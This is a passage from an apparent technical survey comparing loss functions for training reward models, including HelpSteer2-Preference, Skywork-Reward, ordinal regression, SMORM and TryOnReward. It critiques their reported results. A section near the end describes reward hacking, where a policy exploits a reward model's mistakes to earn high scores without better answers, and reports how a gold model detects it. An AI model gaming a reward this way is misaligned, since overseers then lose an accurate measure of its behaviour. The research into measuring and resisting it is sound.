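The combined loss improves system-level rank correlation over ordinary absolute error by 0.012 for impression and 0.020 for text match. For individual clips, the text match correlation rises more, from 0.576 to 0.644. The natural next test would have been to combine the gap term with ordinary absolute error, but Yang and colleagues didn't do this.

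### Dropping the ratings and keeping the order

Webber, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparator Loss*, take a different approach. They score how severely a neurological disease affects someone's speech, where doctors use several incompatible scales. If recording $b$ comes from a more severe group than recording $a$, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; s_a - s_b + \epsilon\big).$$

Pairs from the same group have zero loss. The term is strictly contrastive because it uses only the order. When the model gives the same score to two samples from different groups, the loss is $\epsilon$ and its gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 1, however similar the groups are. A model that has collapsed to a single score therefore still gets a training signal from these pairs. The gradient becomes zero once the gap reaches $\epsilon$, so this loss, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, doesn't keep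 widening gaps. However, $\epsilon$ sets only a minimum gap, and the scores have no fixed scale.

Webber and colleagues say that leaving out a regression term lets them mix labels from different scales, as long as both labels in a pair use the same scale. Removing the regression term from UTMOS wouldn't be enough, because its gap term would still treat a two-point difference on a four-point scale the same as one on a seven-point scale. Mixing becomes possible if the loss ignores the size of the rated gap. Standardising each scale first, as Takano and Yoshida do for each listener, might also work and would keep some information about that size.

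They haven't yet tested mixing the losses. Their training labels put 1,111 speakers into just three groups: no condition, a condition that doesn't yet affect speech, and one that does. On six sets of clinical ratings not used in training, their model's rank correlations averaged 0.72, against 0.70 for a model trained by squared error on the group numbers 0, 1 and 2. The squared-error model did better on one of the six, a set of Mandarin recordings, by 0.74 to 0.65. The two models used different pretrained networks and the settings that worked best for each loss, so the loss may not explain the small difference in averages.

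### Scoring essays against a reference

Essay scoring models need to get the scores right as well as the ranking, because each student receives a grade. The standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with human graders and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so shifting every predicted score by a point lowers kappa.

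Xie, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Essay Scoring via Pairwise Contrastive Regression*, train a model on pairs of essays to predict the gap between their scores, using squared error. Despite the name, their loss is plain score-gap regression. To grade a new essay, the model compares it with $M$ essays that already have grades:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\Delta_m + y_m\big),$$

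where $\Delta_m$ is the predicted gap to reference essay $m$, and $y_m$ is that essay's grade. Suppose three references have grades of 6, 8 and 9, and the predicted gaps are 1.5, −0.8 and −1.6. The estimates are 7.5, 7.2 and 7.4, and the new essay gets 7.4.

The references mainly replace the missing regression term. The network computes features for each essay, subtracts one set from the other and applies a single output unit with no constant. If that unit is linear, the predicted gap is just $u(x)-u(x_m)$, where $u$ is an ordinary scorer. The formula becomes

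$$\hat{s} = u(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(y_m-u(x_m)\big).$$

The second part is the same for every new essay, so the references add one constant that sets the overall level of the scores. More references make this constant more accurate, which fits the finding that performance rises with $M$ and levels off beyond about 40. A linear output unit guarantees that predicted gaps add up consistently across three essays, although Xie, Cai and colleagues say that no network can guarantee this.

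On a public collection of essays on eight topics, the model's average kappa was 0.817. A version that predicted grades directly reached 0.770, and one trained only to pick the better of two essays reached 0.796. The 0.796 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how a model that only orders pairs can produce grades. The comparison with the version that predicted grades directly is more useful, although that version also had a different output layer.

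Xie, Cai and colleagues also report results for R2BERT, an earlier scorer trained on a weighted sum of pointwise regression and ListNet ranking losses, with weights that changed during training. Its kappa was 0.794 with both losses, 0.768 with regression alone and 0.756 with ranking alone. Combining the losses worked better than using either alone, unlike in the English results for UTMOS.

Other essay scorers keep comparison and grading separate. *Rank-Then-Score* (2025) compares an essay with graded references to narrow down the possible scores, then uses a second model to predict the score. *Pair2Score* (Hallaç and Oğul, 2026) trains a one-billion-parameter language model on pairs of essays with the Bradley–Terry loss, then retrains it to predict grades for grammar, vocabulary and syntax. It compares eight versions with a model trained only on grades.

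Hallaç and Oğul report that the best of their eight versions trained on pairs first beat the grades-only model on all three traits, and that at least one version beat it in 11 of 15 test runs. But they picked the winners after seeing the test results. If training on pairs first made no difference, one of the eight versions would still score highest of the nine models in about 13 of 15 runs, so 11 is no evidence of a benefit. Averaged over the eight versions, training on pairs first lowered kappa by about 0.012 on every trait. A single pass over the pairs did less harm on average than longer training. The pairs were derived from the same grades used in the second stage, so they gave the model no new information about the essays.

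## HelpSteer2-Preference: ratings first, then comparisons

In a study published at ICLR in 2025, Wang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, collected comparisons separately from ratings, unlike Hallaç and Oğul. They wanted to know whether regression or Bradley–Terry training makes the better reward model. Existing public datasets couldn't settle this because each had labels in only one format, so comparing the two methods also meant comparing different prompts, responses and annotators.

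The helpfulness ratings in the dataset run from 0 to 4. The form for comparing two responses has seven options. Six of them name the better response and the strength of the preference, coded from −3 to 3 without a 0. The seventh is for pairs in which neither response is valid. The form has no option for a tie because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look hard for differences.

Three to five people compared most pairs, and they often disagreed. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest answers, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the roughly 10% of pairs whose three closest answers spanned more than 2 points. For example, a pair with answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points. Wang and colleagues also dropped about 22% of the remaining pairs because their average rounded to 0, as it does for −1, −1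 and 1. That left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

The filtering raised the annotators' agreement (weighted kappa) from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic, because removing answers that disagree raises agreement regardless of their quality.

The comparisons add the most information where the ratings are tied, since annotators still preferred one response in 45.5% of those pairs. Strong preferences mostly repeat what the ratings already show, since the helpfulness ratings differ by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of those cases.

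### Three uses of preference strength

Let $d$ be the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and let $m$ be the strength of the preference, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{Regular}} = -\log\sigma(d), \qquad L_{\mathrm{Margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m), \qquad L_{\mathrm{Scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(d)$$

The Regular loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which does not use preference strength. The Margin loss is the one Meta used for Llama 2. HelpSteer2-Preference proposes the Scaled loss, which has the same effect as including every "much better" pair in the dataset three times.

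Suppose the model predicts a gap of 1. The table gives each loss and its pull on the gap for a slight and a strong preference.

| Loss | Slight preference ($m=1$) | Strong preference ($m=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.313, pull 0.27 | 0.313, pull 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.693, pull 0.50 | 2.127, pull 0.88 |
| Scaled | 0.313, pull 0.27 | 0.940, pull 0.81 |

Margin's loss of 2.127 is the high value that worried Wang and colleagues, but training updates depend on the slope of the loss, not its value. Here, Margin's slope widens the gap in the right direction and is nearly the same as Scaled's.

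The two losses differ much more at other gaps. These are their pulls on a strong preference:

| Loss | Gap −3 | Gap 0 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 2.86 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

Margin keeps widening the gap in a strong pair whose scores are already 3 apart, while Scaled barely changes that gap and applies its extra force to strong pairs that are tied or in the wrong order. If a scorer has collapsed and gives every response the same score, Scaled separates strong pairs three times as fast as slight ones, compared with only 1.3 times as fast for Margin.

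However, Scaled doesn't give strong preferences a larger target gap. If nine out of ten similar comparisons go the same way, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20 whether they all have strength 1 or all have strength 3. The weights change the target only when strengths are mixed. Suppose the model can't distinguish ten pairs, and one kind of response wins six of them slightly while the other wins four of them strongly. Under Regular, the first kind scores 0.41 higher. Scaled multiplies each strong win by 3, so the weighted totals are 6 and 12, and the second kind scores 0.69 higher. Vanhems and colleagues weight pairs by their rated gaps for the same reason, to make the order follow average quality instead of the number of wins.

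Meta's own test of the margin, in *Llama 2* (2023), is one of the few to examine the spread of the scores. Annotators graded their preferences on four levels, and Meta tried margins of up to 1 and up to 3, with no margin for the weakest grade. Accuracy rose from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the small one and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on the closest ones. The margin was meant to express degrees of preference, but it moved the scores towards a yes-or-no judgement by pushing them into two clusters, one high and one low, and larger margins made this split stronger.

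### Regression first, then Bradley–Terry

Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained one copy on the helpfulness ratings with squared error, in two passes over the data. They trained other copies on the comparisons with each of the three losses, in a single pass because further passes led to overfitting. Finally, they continued training the finished regression model on the comparisons. This procedure applies the two losses one after the other, whereas TryOnReward and other later systems train one model on both at the same time.

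The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each task has a chosen and a rejected response, and the overall score is the average accuracy across the four categories. The regression model scored 93.0. The Bradley–Terry models scored as follows:

| Loss | From scratch | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
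| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Initializing training from the regression model added between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The Scaled loss beat the Regular loss by 1.2 points when training from scratch and by 1.0 points when starting from the regression model. The two gains are roughly independent and about equal in size.

But regression alone reached 93.0. Training on the comparisons afterward lowered that score by 0.3 points with Regular, left it unchanged with Margin and raised it by 0.7 with Scaled.

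Even that 0.7 seems to come from the new labels rather than the contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues repeated the second stage with the same Scaled loss, but with pairs made from the helpfulness ratings, and the model scored 92.9. As with the essay scorers, a contrastive loss did not improve accuracy when the model had already learned from the same information.

The order of the stages also matters. A model trained with Scaled first and regression second reached only 92.2, below either method alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scores the model gives when regression begins. Bradley–Terry scores can be anywhere between about −35 and 5, so a response rated 2 might start at −15, with a squared error of 289. Training must first correct these large errors, which may damage what the model has learned. Shifting and shrinking the scores before the second stage would avoid this problem,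 so the result doesn't show that comparisons have to come last.

All these differences are small. With 2,985 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four checkpoints from each run and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, so every figure is somewhat too high. The results are also noisy. Regular and Margin trained from scratch have equal averages, but Margin is 4.1 points better on safety and 3.1 points worse on reasoning.

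Filtering the annotations may have mattered as much as the loss. When Wang and colleagues kept the pairs with wide disagreement, the best two-stage model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also averaged all the answers instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3. Separately, removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3.

NVIDIA later used Scaled in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), citing this comparison. Lambert writes that most developers still reduce graded preferences to chosen and rejected, and that using the strength of a preference "has not converged as a standard practice".

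### Extrapolating the weights

The last step took the score from 93.7 to 94.1 without any further training. It uses a method called ExPO, from *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), which compares a model's weights before and after a stage of training and moves them further in the same direction. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the regression model and $\theta_1$ for the weights after Scaled training, the new weights are

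$$\theta = \theta_0 + 1.52\,(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

A weight that training moved from 0.10 to 0.14 ends up at about 0.16. A factor of 0 would give the regression model, a factor of 1 would give the Scaled model, and a factor in between would give a compromise. A factor of 1.52 goes past the Scaled model, so this step moves the scorer further from regression instead of balancing the two losses. If scores changed in proportion to the weights, a pair with a score gap of 1 under the regression model and 3 under the Scaled model would end up with a gap of about 4.

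The gain of 0.4 is weak evidence for the method. Wang and colleagues tried factors from 1.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, found that 1.6 scored best, and then searched around it in steps of 0.01. The best factor in the second search was 1.52, although 1.5 had scored lower than 1.6 in the first. Such uneven scores suggest that the search was partly selecting for noise.

On October 1, 2024, the resulting reward model topped the RewardBench leaderboard, ahead of more than 140 others. Wang and colleagues then used it to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a policy. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts, the policy's score rose from 55.7 to 85.0 with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method than PPO. With PPO and the same reward model, it reached only 58.6, so the gain depended heavily on the training method. PPO with an older regression scorer gave 49.3,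 but that scorer also had a different base model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the losses.

HelpSteer2-Preference also tests the three losses in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The Arena Hard scores were 52.8 for Regular, 52.6 for Margin and 52.9 for Scaled, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points, so scaling made no detectable difference.

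### Accuracy without a measure of spread

Wang and colleagues compared their scorers by accuracy, not by how widely the scores spread. They reported no separation ratio for any model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the second stage prevented or reversed compression.

The regression model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, and each has a meaning. A 4, for instance, stands for a perfectly helpful response. The final model's scores on RewardBench run from −33.5 to 2.65, a range about nine times as wide. A few extreme responses could account for much of that width, and a wide range over the whole benchmark doesn't guarantee wide gaps between answers to the same prompt. HelpSteer2-Preference plots the final model's gaps within prompts but doesn't compare them with the regression model's.

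The scores also lost their zero point, so they no longer had the meaning they had after regression. A response with a score of −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data by a fixed threshold. They prefer Bradley–Terry models, which were the most accurate, for reinforcement learning.

Compressing the reward scale might not have done much harm in HelpSteer2-Preference's own reinforcement learning. The REINFORCE run used a KL weight of 0.01, so at the optimum a reward gap of just 0.1 would multiply the odds of the better answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A narrower scale could have slowed training, but it would hardly have limited the final policy.

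### Skywork's comparison of losses

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, found no benefit from changing the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained Google's language model Gemma-2-27B on about 80,000 pairs of responses labelled only as chosen and rejected, and tried several alternative losses meant to widen the gap between their scores.

| Loss | Formula | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | 93.8 |
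| Focal | $-(1-\sigma(d))^{\gamma}\log\sigma(d)$ | 93.6 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,m-d)$ | 93.3 |
| Margin squared error | $(d-m)^2$ | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy on each response | $-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log(1-\sigma(s_l))$ | 87.6 |

Focal loss weights difficult pairs more heavily than easy ones. With $\gamma = 2$, a tied pair keeps 25% of its Bradley–Terry loss, but a pair with a gap of 3 keeps only 0.2%. Webber and colleagues use the hinge loss formula for disordered speech, with $m$ as the minimum gap.

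Margin squared error is the closest of these losses to a regression term. It regresses the score gap onto the same target $m$ for every pair, however strong the preference. These targets can conflict. If A is preferred to B and B to C, the target is $m$ for the A–B, B–C and A–C gaps, but the third gap must equal the sum of the first two. The loss is smallest when the first two gaps are $\tfrac23 m$ and the third is $\tfrac43 m$. The lower score of margin squared error is therefore evidence against arbitrary fixed gaps, but it is little evidence about gaps taken from ratings.

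Cross-entropy on each response did far worse than the rest, mainly because its accuracy on ordinary chat fell to 74.9%. This pointwise loss labels every chosen response good and every rejected one bad, although the rejected answer to one prompt may be better than the chosen answer to another. These labels are much cruder than a five-point rating.

Most of the other differences are within the noise. None of the alternatives used the strength of preference, so the result doesn't contradict the gain from Scaled. But the result and Meta's decision to drop the margin, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), both count against the idea that pushing pairs further apart improves accuracy by itself.

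RewardBench is also an unreliable way to compare these losses. The RewardBench team found that about 5,000 of Skywork's training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Removing them raised the score to 94.3, so the overlap probably hadn't inflated it. But *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that the original Skywork model averages only 57.8 on three other evaluations, while GPT-4o, which scores 86.7 on RewardBench, averages 66.2. Wang and colleagues also found that their best model was within about 2 points of Skywork's on the hard chat tasks with human labels, but 11 to 19 points behind on those where GPT-4 had picked the winner, perhaps because Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

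### Learning the boundaries between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues object to scalings as well as hand-picked margins, and call both "ad-hoc". Developers also have to choose new numbers whenever the form changes. Afsharrad and colleagues instead propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

The model predicts a gap $d$ as before. It also learns three boundaries, $b_1 < b_2 < b_3$, with mirror images on the negative side. A gap between $-b_1$ and $b_1$ corresponds to a tie, between $b_1$ and $b_2$ to slightly better, between $b_2$ and $b_3$ to better, and above $b_3$ to much better. Annotators don't apply the boundaries exactly, so each grade gets a probability:

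$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(b_2-d)-\sigma(b_1-d), \qquad P(\text{much better}) = \sigma(d-b_3).$$

The loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the annotators' grade. Suppose the boundaries are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and the predicted gap is 1. The model assigns a probability of 24% to "slightly better", 20% each to a tie and "better", and 18% to "much better". The remaining 18% goes to the three grades in which the other response wins.

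This loss behaves like regression for some labels and like a contrastive term for others. For a pair labelled "slightly better", it is lowest at a gap of 1, halfway between the two boundaries, so it pulls wider gaps back in. The label "much better" has no upper boundary, so the formula becomes $-\log\sigma(d-b_3)$. This is the Margin loss with a learned margin, and it keeps widening the gap however large the gap already is.

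Learning the boundaries doesn't determine the scale of the scores, though. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls within its correct interval, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. In their experiments, the boundaries and scores kept growing unless the loss included a penalty on the squared boundaries. The choice of penalty therefore helps set the spread of the scores, so developers still have a number to pick.

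They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two NVIDIA datasets. The table averages the six results on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. Soft labels, a third hand-tuned method, turn each grade into a fixed probability such as 0.95 or 0.75.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, mirrored boundaries | 78.5 | 63.8 |
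| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |

Ordinal regression has the best average on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, but it leads the next method by only 1.7 points on one and 1.0 on the other. On RewardBench, it beat all three hand-tuned methods in three of the six settings. Scaled beat Margin on RewardBench but lost to it on RM-Bench, so the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for Scaled may not hold generally.

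Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted a share of the training labels by moving them up or down one grade. The RewardBench score was 84.3 with no labels moved, 82.8 with a quarter moved, 80.8 with three quarters moved, and 84.6 with all of them moved. Corrupting every label is unlikely to improve the scorer, so differences of a few points between single runs probably mean little. The shifts never change which response is preferred, which helps explain why the scorer still performed well. The results also suggest that accurate grades of preference strength add little to pairwise accuracy.

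Ordinal regression does predict preference strength better. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted grade boundaries to the score gaps of scorers that were already trained. Margin reached 16.1% and 48.7%, and Scaled 10.9% and 37.1%. These baselines are suspiciously weak. If the test pairs have the same mix of grades as the dataset of Wang and colleagues, calling every pair a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55%. They fitted the boundaries on the training pairs, whose gaps are probably wider than those of new pairs because the scorers had already learned them. Fitting on held-out pairs would be a fairer test.

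Afsharrad and colleagues also argue that their ordinal scorer makes milder mistakes. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley–Terry scorer put 433 pairs in the wrong order, by an average of 3.83 points, while the ordinal scorer got 282 wrong, by an average of 0.50. Making fewer errors is a real improvement, but the errors may be smaller only because the two scorers use different scales. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry scores by 7.6 would also bring the average error down to 0.50 without changing any decision. A fairer comparison would divide the size of each scorer's wrong gaps by the size of its correct ones.

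## Two heads on one model: SMORM and TryOnReward

Wang and colleagues trained a scorer on ratings first and then on comparisons. SMORM and TryOnReward learn from both at once, with a separate small output layer, or head, for each kind of data. In each model, one large network turns an item into a list of numbers, called features. One head converts the features into a score and learns from comparisons. The other head takes the same features as input and learns from ratings.

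Training two heads differs from adding two losses on one score because no loss ties the heads' outputs together. Ratings of 4 and 2 therefore don't train the comparison head to put its scores two points apart. The ratings can change its scores only by changing the features the two heads share.

### How one head's loss reaches the other

Let $h$ be an item's features, $w_M$ the weights of the rating head and $w_S$ the weights of the comparison head. Each head's score is its weights times the features. Suppose the rating head has collapsed and gives 3 to two answers rated 4 and 2. If training could move the features freely, one step on the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1 would move the first answer's features by $0.2\,w_M$ and the second's by $-0.2\,w_M$. The comparison head's gap would then change by

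$$0.4\,w_S^\top w_M.$$

If both heads have length 1 and point the same way, the gap grows by 0.4. If they are at right angles, it doesn't change.

The step is useful even then. For a tied pair, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to $w_S$ is minus half the difference between the two answers' features, so the comparison head can turn towards that difference unless the features are identical. A head that rates several attributes makes identical features less likely, because it needs different features to rate verbosity correctly when two equally helpful answers differ in length.

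*Robometer* (2026), which scores videos of robots, shows how much the comparison task can affect the rest of a shared network. Its network predicts how far the robot has got with a task and whether it succeeded, and also learns from preferences between videos. When the network predicted preferences from both videos together, instead of scoring each separately with a Bradley–Terry loss, the reward's alignment score rose from 0.862 to 0.948 and its rank correlation from 0.325 to 0.655. The progress head still uses one video's features, so the gain presumably came through the shared network.

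### The SMORM loss

SMORM comes from *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which appeared at ICLR 2026. Its loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(h_w-h_l)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\big\|w_M^\top h - y\big\|^2,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and $y$ is a list of ratings. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, the ratings cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The comparisons $D_S$ and the ratings $D_M$ can come from different prompts and answers, which is convenient because comparisons are much easier to collect.

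After training, developers can use the comparison head's score (SMORM-F), the average of the rating head's scores (SMORM-L), or the average of those two values (SMORM-M). In SMORM-M, whichever head has the wider spread will dominate the average, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the scale of the comparison score.

### What the theorems prove

The paper links the two losses through the preference probabilities they imply. The sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so an error in the predicted gap changes the predicted probability by at most a quarter of that error. The paper then bounds the gap error by the mean squared error of the individual scores:

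$$|P - P^\star| \le \tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability and $P^\star$ the true one. Accurate scores therefore give accurate preferences.

The constant is too small for a collapsed pair. If the true scores are 4 and 2 and the model gives both 3, the true probability is 88% and the predicted one is 50%, a difference of 0.38. The mean squared error is 1, so the formula's bound is only 0.35. The constant is large enough when the errors in the two scores are unrelated, but in a collapsed pair they have opposite signs, which makes the error in the score gap larger. Replacing the right-hand side with $\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$ fixes the problem.

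The first theorem concerns the two heads' scores for the same answer. It states that

$$r_M \ge c\,r_S - \varepsilon,$$

where $r_S$ is the comparison head's score, $r_M$ is the average of the attribute scores, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The main assumption is that the attributes, taken together, correlate positively with overall quality. In the paper's algebra, this amounts to assuming that the rating head gives preferred answers a higher average score than rejected ones. The constant $c$ is then the average gap from the rating head divided by the average gap from the comparison head.

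The assumption is reasonable, but the conclusion is weak. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, comparison scores of 3 and 1 guarantee attribute averages of at least −0.5 and −1.5. These lower bounds don't determine which answer has the higher average. The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss on the grounds that both give $w_S$ the same direction. This is true if the feature differences are normally distributed, but not in general. The proof also treats the features as fixed, so it would apply equally to two heads fitted separately to a frozen network. It helps explain why the heads agree, but not why training them together would improve either.

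The second theorem addresses that question using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a model's weights. For large datasets, the variance of the estimated weights is the inverse of the information. If comparisons alone provide 4 units of information about a weight, the variance is 0.25. If ratings add 12 units, for a total of 16, the variance falls to 0.0625. Less variable weights give less variable scores, so the expected squared error of both heads falls.

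This argument requires a network that can fit both sets of labels without compromise. If it can't, training on ratings may move the features away from what the comparison head needs, and the resulting bias could outweigh the lower variance. The positive correlation that the paper invokes is unnecessary. The extra information enters as a square, so an attribute that falls as quality rises would be just as useful. The theorem also compares training on more labels with training on fewer, so some improvement is unsurprising.

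### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

The main experiments trained Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They paired the larger set with ratings written by GPT models and the smaller set with the human ratings from HelpSteer2. GRM, an earlier method, is a useful control because it also adds a second loss on the shared features, but that loss uses no ratings and instead trains the model to keep its ability to generate text. The table shows RewardBench scores, and GRM's score in each row is the best of its four versions.

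| Model and comparisons | Comparisons only | Best GRM | SMORM comparison head | Ratings only | SMORM rating head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Each head beats the same head trained alone in every row. But for the comparison head, GRM achieves roughly 70% to 90% of the gain without any ratings, so most of the benefit may come from a second task that keeps the features general, and only a small part from the quality information in the ratings. The rating head gains more, by up to 13.9 points, but it also had more to learn from the other dataset, and a plain average that weights verbosity and correctness equally is a poor way to rank answers.

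A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model controls for the extra labels by deriving its comparisons from the ratings. Adding the comparison loss raised the rating head's score from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with the GPT ratings. Wang and colleagues found no such benefit when they made comparisons from ratings, but their regression model already scored 93.0. The regression models here were barely better than guessing, so the comparison loss may have helped mainly because training with regression alone had failed.

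*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback comparisons and HelpSteer2 ratings, then reports its accuracy on two benchmarks not used in training.

| Test | Comparisons only | GRM | SMORM comparison head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.0 |
| HHH-Alignment, 400,000 | 73.4 | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| MT-Bench, 400,000 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
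| Unified-Feedback, 40,000 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 72.9 |
| HHH-Alignment, 40,000 | 70.3 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| MT-Bench, 40,000 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 73.0 |

SMORM outperforms training on comparisons alone in all six tests. The improvement is larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data only for HHH-Alignment, so only one benchmark supports the claim that ratings help most with unfamiliar data. On MT-Bench with 400,000 comparisons, an ensemble of three ordinary scorers reached 73.7, slightly higher than SMORM.

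The weight on the rating loss had little effect in SMORM. The comparison head fell slightly below the single-head scorer only at a weight of 10, and the rating head did so only at a weight of 0.01. This makes sense with separate heads, since the weight affects the shared features but doesn't change the target of either score.

### The 7B model and the 70B baseline

With Mistral 7B, SMORM's rating head scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scorer trained on the same HelpSteer2 ratings. The difference is well within the noise, and the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 comparisons.

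For this test, SMORM also had the advantage of an extra network, trained on the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss, that chose how much weight to give each attribute. With a plain average of the attributes, the 7B model scored only 79.9, so about nine of SMORM's points came from the weighting and not from better features. The 70B scorer's attribute weights had also been tuned, so the comparison isn't unfair on that point. Its 88.8 wasn't the limit for regression at that size, since Wang and colleagues reached 93.0. These results suggest that plentiful comparisons can make up for a much smaller model when ratings are scarce.

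### More reliable gaps, but not wider ones

The SMORM paper also reports the gaps between preferred and rejected answers on RM-Bench, which bear directly on discriminability. The table covers tasks where the two answers share a style but differ in a key piece of information.

| Attribute | Ratings only: mean gap (standard deviation) | SMORM: mean gap (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 (0.91) | 0.43 (0.79) |
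| Correctness | 0.00 (1.24) | 0.43 (0.82) |
| Complexity | 0.17 (1.14) | −0.02 (0.33) |
| Verbosity | 0.00 (0.74) | 0.01 (0.28) |

The model trained on ratings alone produced large score gaps, but they pointed in the wrong direction almost as often as the right one. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, its helpfulness score would order 53.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.7% for SMORM. Joint training made the direction of the helpfulness gaps more reliable, but their typical size, ignoring direction, stayed at about 0.9.

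The gaps in complexity and verbosity shrank, as they should for answers in the same style. Elsewhere, though, SMORM's verbosity score seems reversed. On average, the preferred answer scores 0.30 lower than the rejected one when it is the more detailed of the two, and 0.33 higher when it is the more concise. Either the code reverses the sign of that attribute or joint training has changed what the head measures.

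### Reward hacking

A policy can learn to earn high rewards without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. To detect it, the SMORM paper also scores the policy's answers with a "gold" model, a 7B model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. If the reward rises while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

In the harder version of the test, the reward models were trained on Skywork's 80,000 comparisons, while the policy answered prompts from Unified-Feedback. With Gemma 2B as the reward model, GRM's gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-N sampling as the number of candidate answers grew towards 405. The gold score of ODIN, a method with separate heads for quality and length, rose in best-of-N sampling but fell during PPO. SMORM's gold scores rose in both PPO and best-of-N sampling and were the highest.

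The best control is a pair of separate models, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings, whose scores the developers averaged. The pair used the same kinds of label as SMORM but shared no features. It resisted reward hacking during PPO, but in best-of-N sampling it did worse than the comparison model alone. SMORM's comparison head did better than the pair in both tests, even though it doesn't use the rating head's output. This is good evidence that the ratings helped by improving the shared features. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so wider score gaps can't explain that result.

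With Mistral 7B as the reward model, the ordinary scorer and GRM showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still had higher gold scores. GPT-4o, used to compare the trained policies' answers, rated the SMORM policy's better than the ordinary scorer policy's in 71% to 76% of cases, and better than the GRM policy's in 66% to 70%.

The SMORM paper explains the difference by tracking the five attributes during training. With the ordinary scorer, complexity and verbosity rose while the other three fell. With SMORM, all five rose. But these scores come from SMORM's own rating head, so they partly show that SMORM's two heads agree.

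### TryOnReward's ranking loss

TryOnReward, from September 2026, scores images of a person wearing a chosen garment. Li and colleagues trained it on 99,286 pairs of images, using the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B as the shared network. TryOnReward separately judges whether the garment matches, whether the person still looks the same, and how good the image is. For each of these qualities, it has a reward head, which learns from comparisons, and a score head, which learns from ratings.

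The reward head outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $u$ instead of a single score. The ranking loss averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both uncertain scores:
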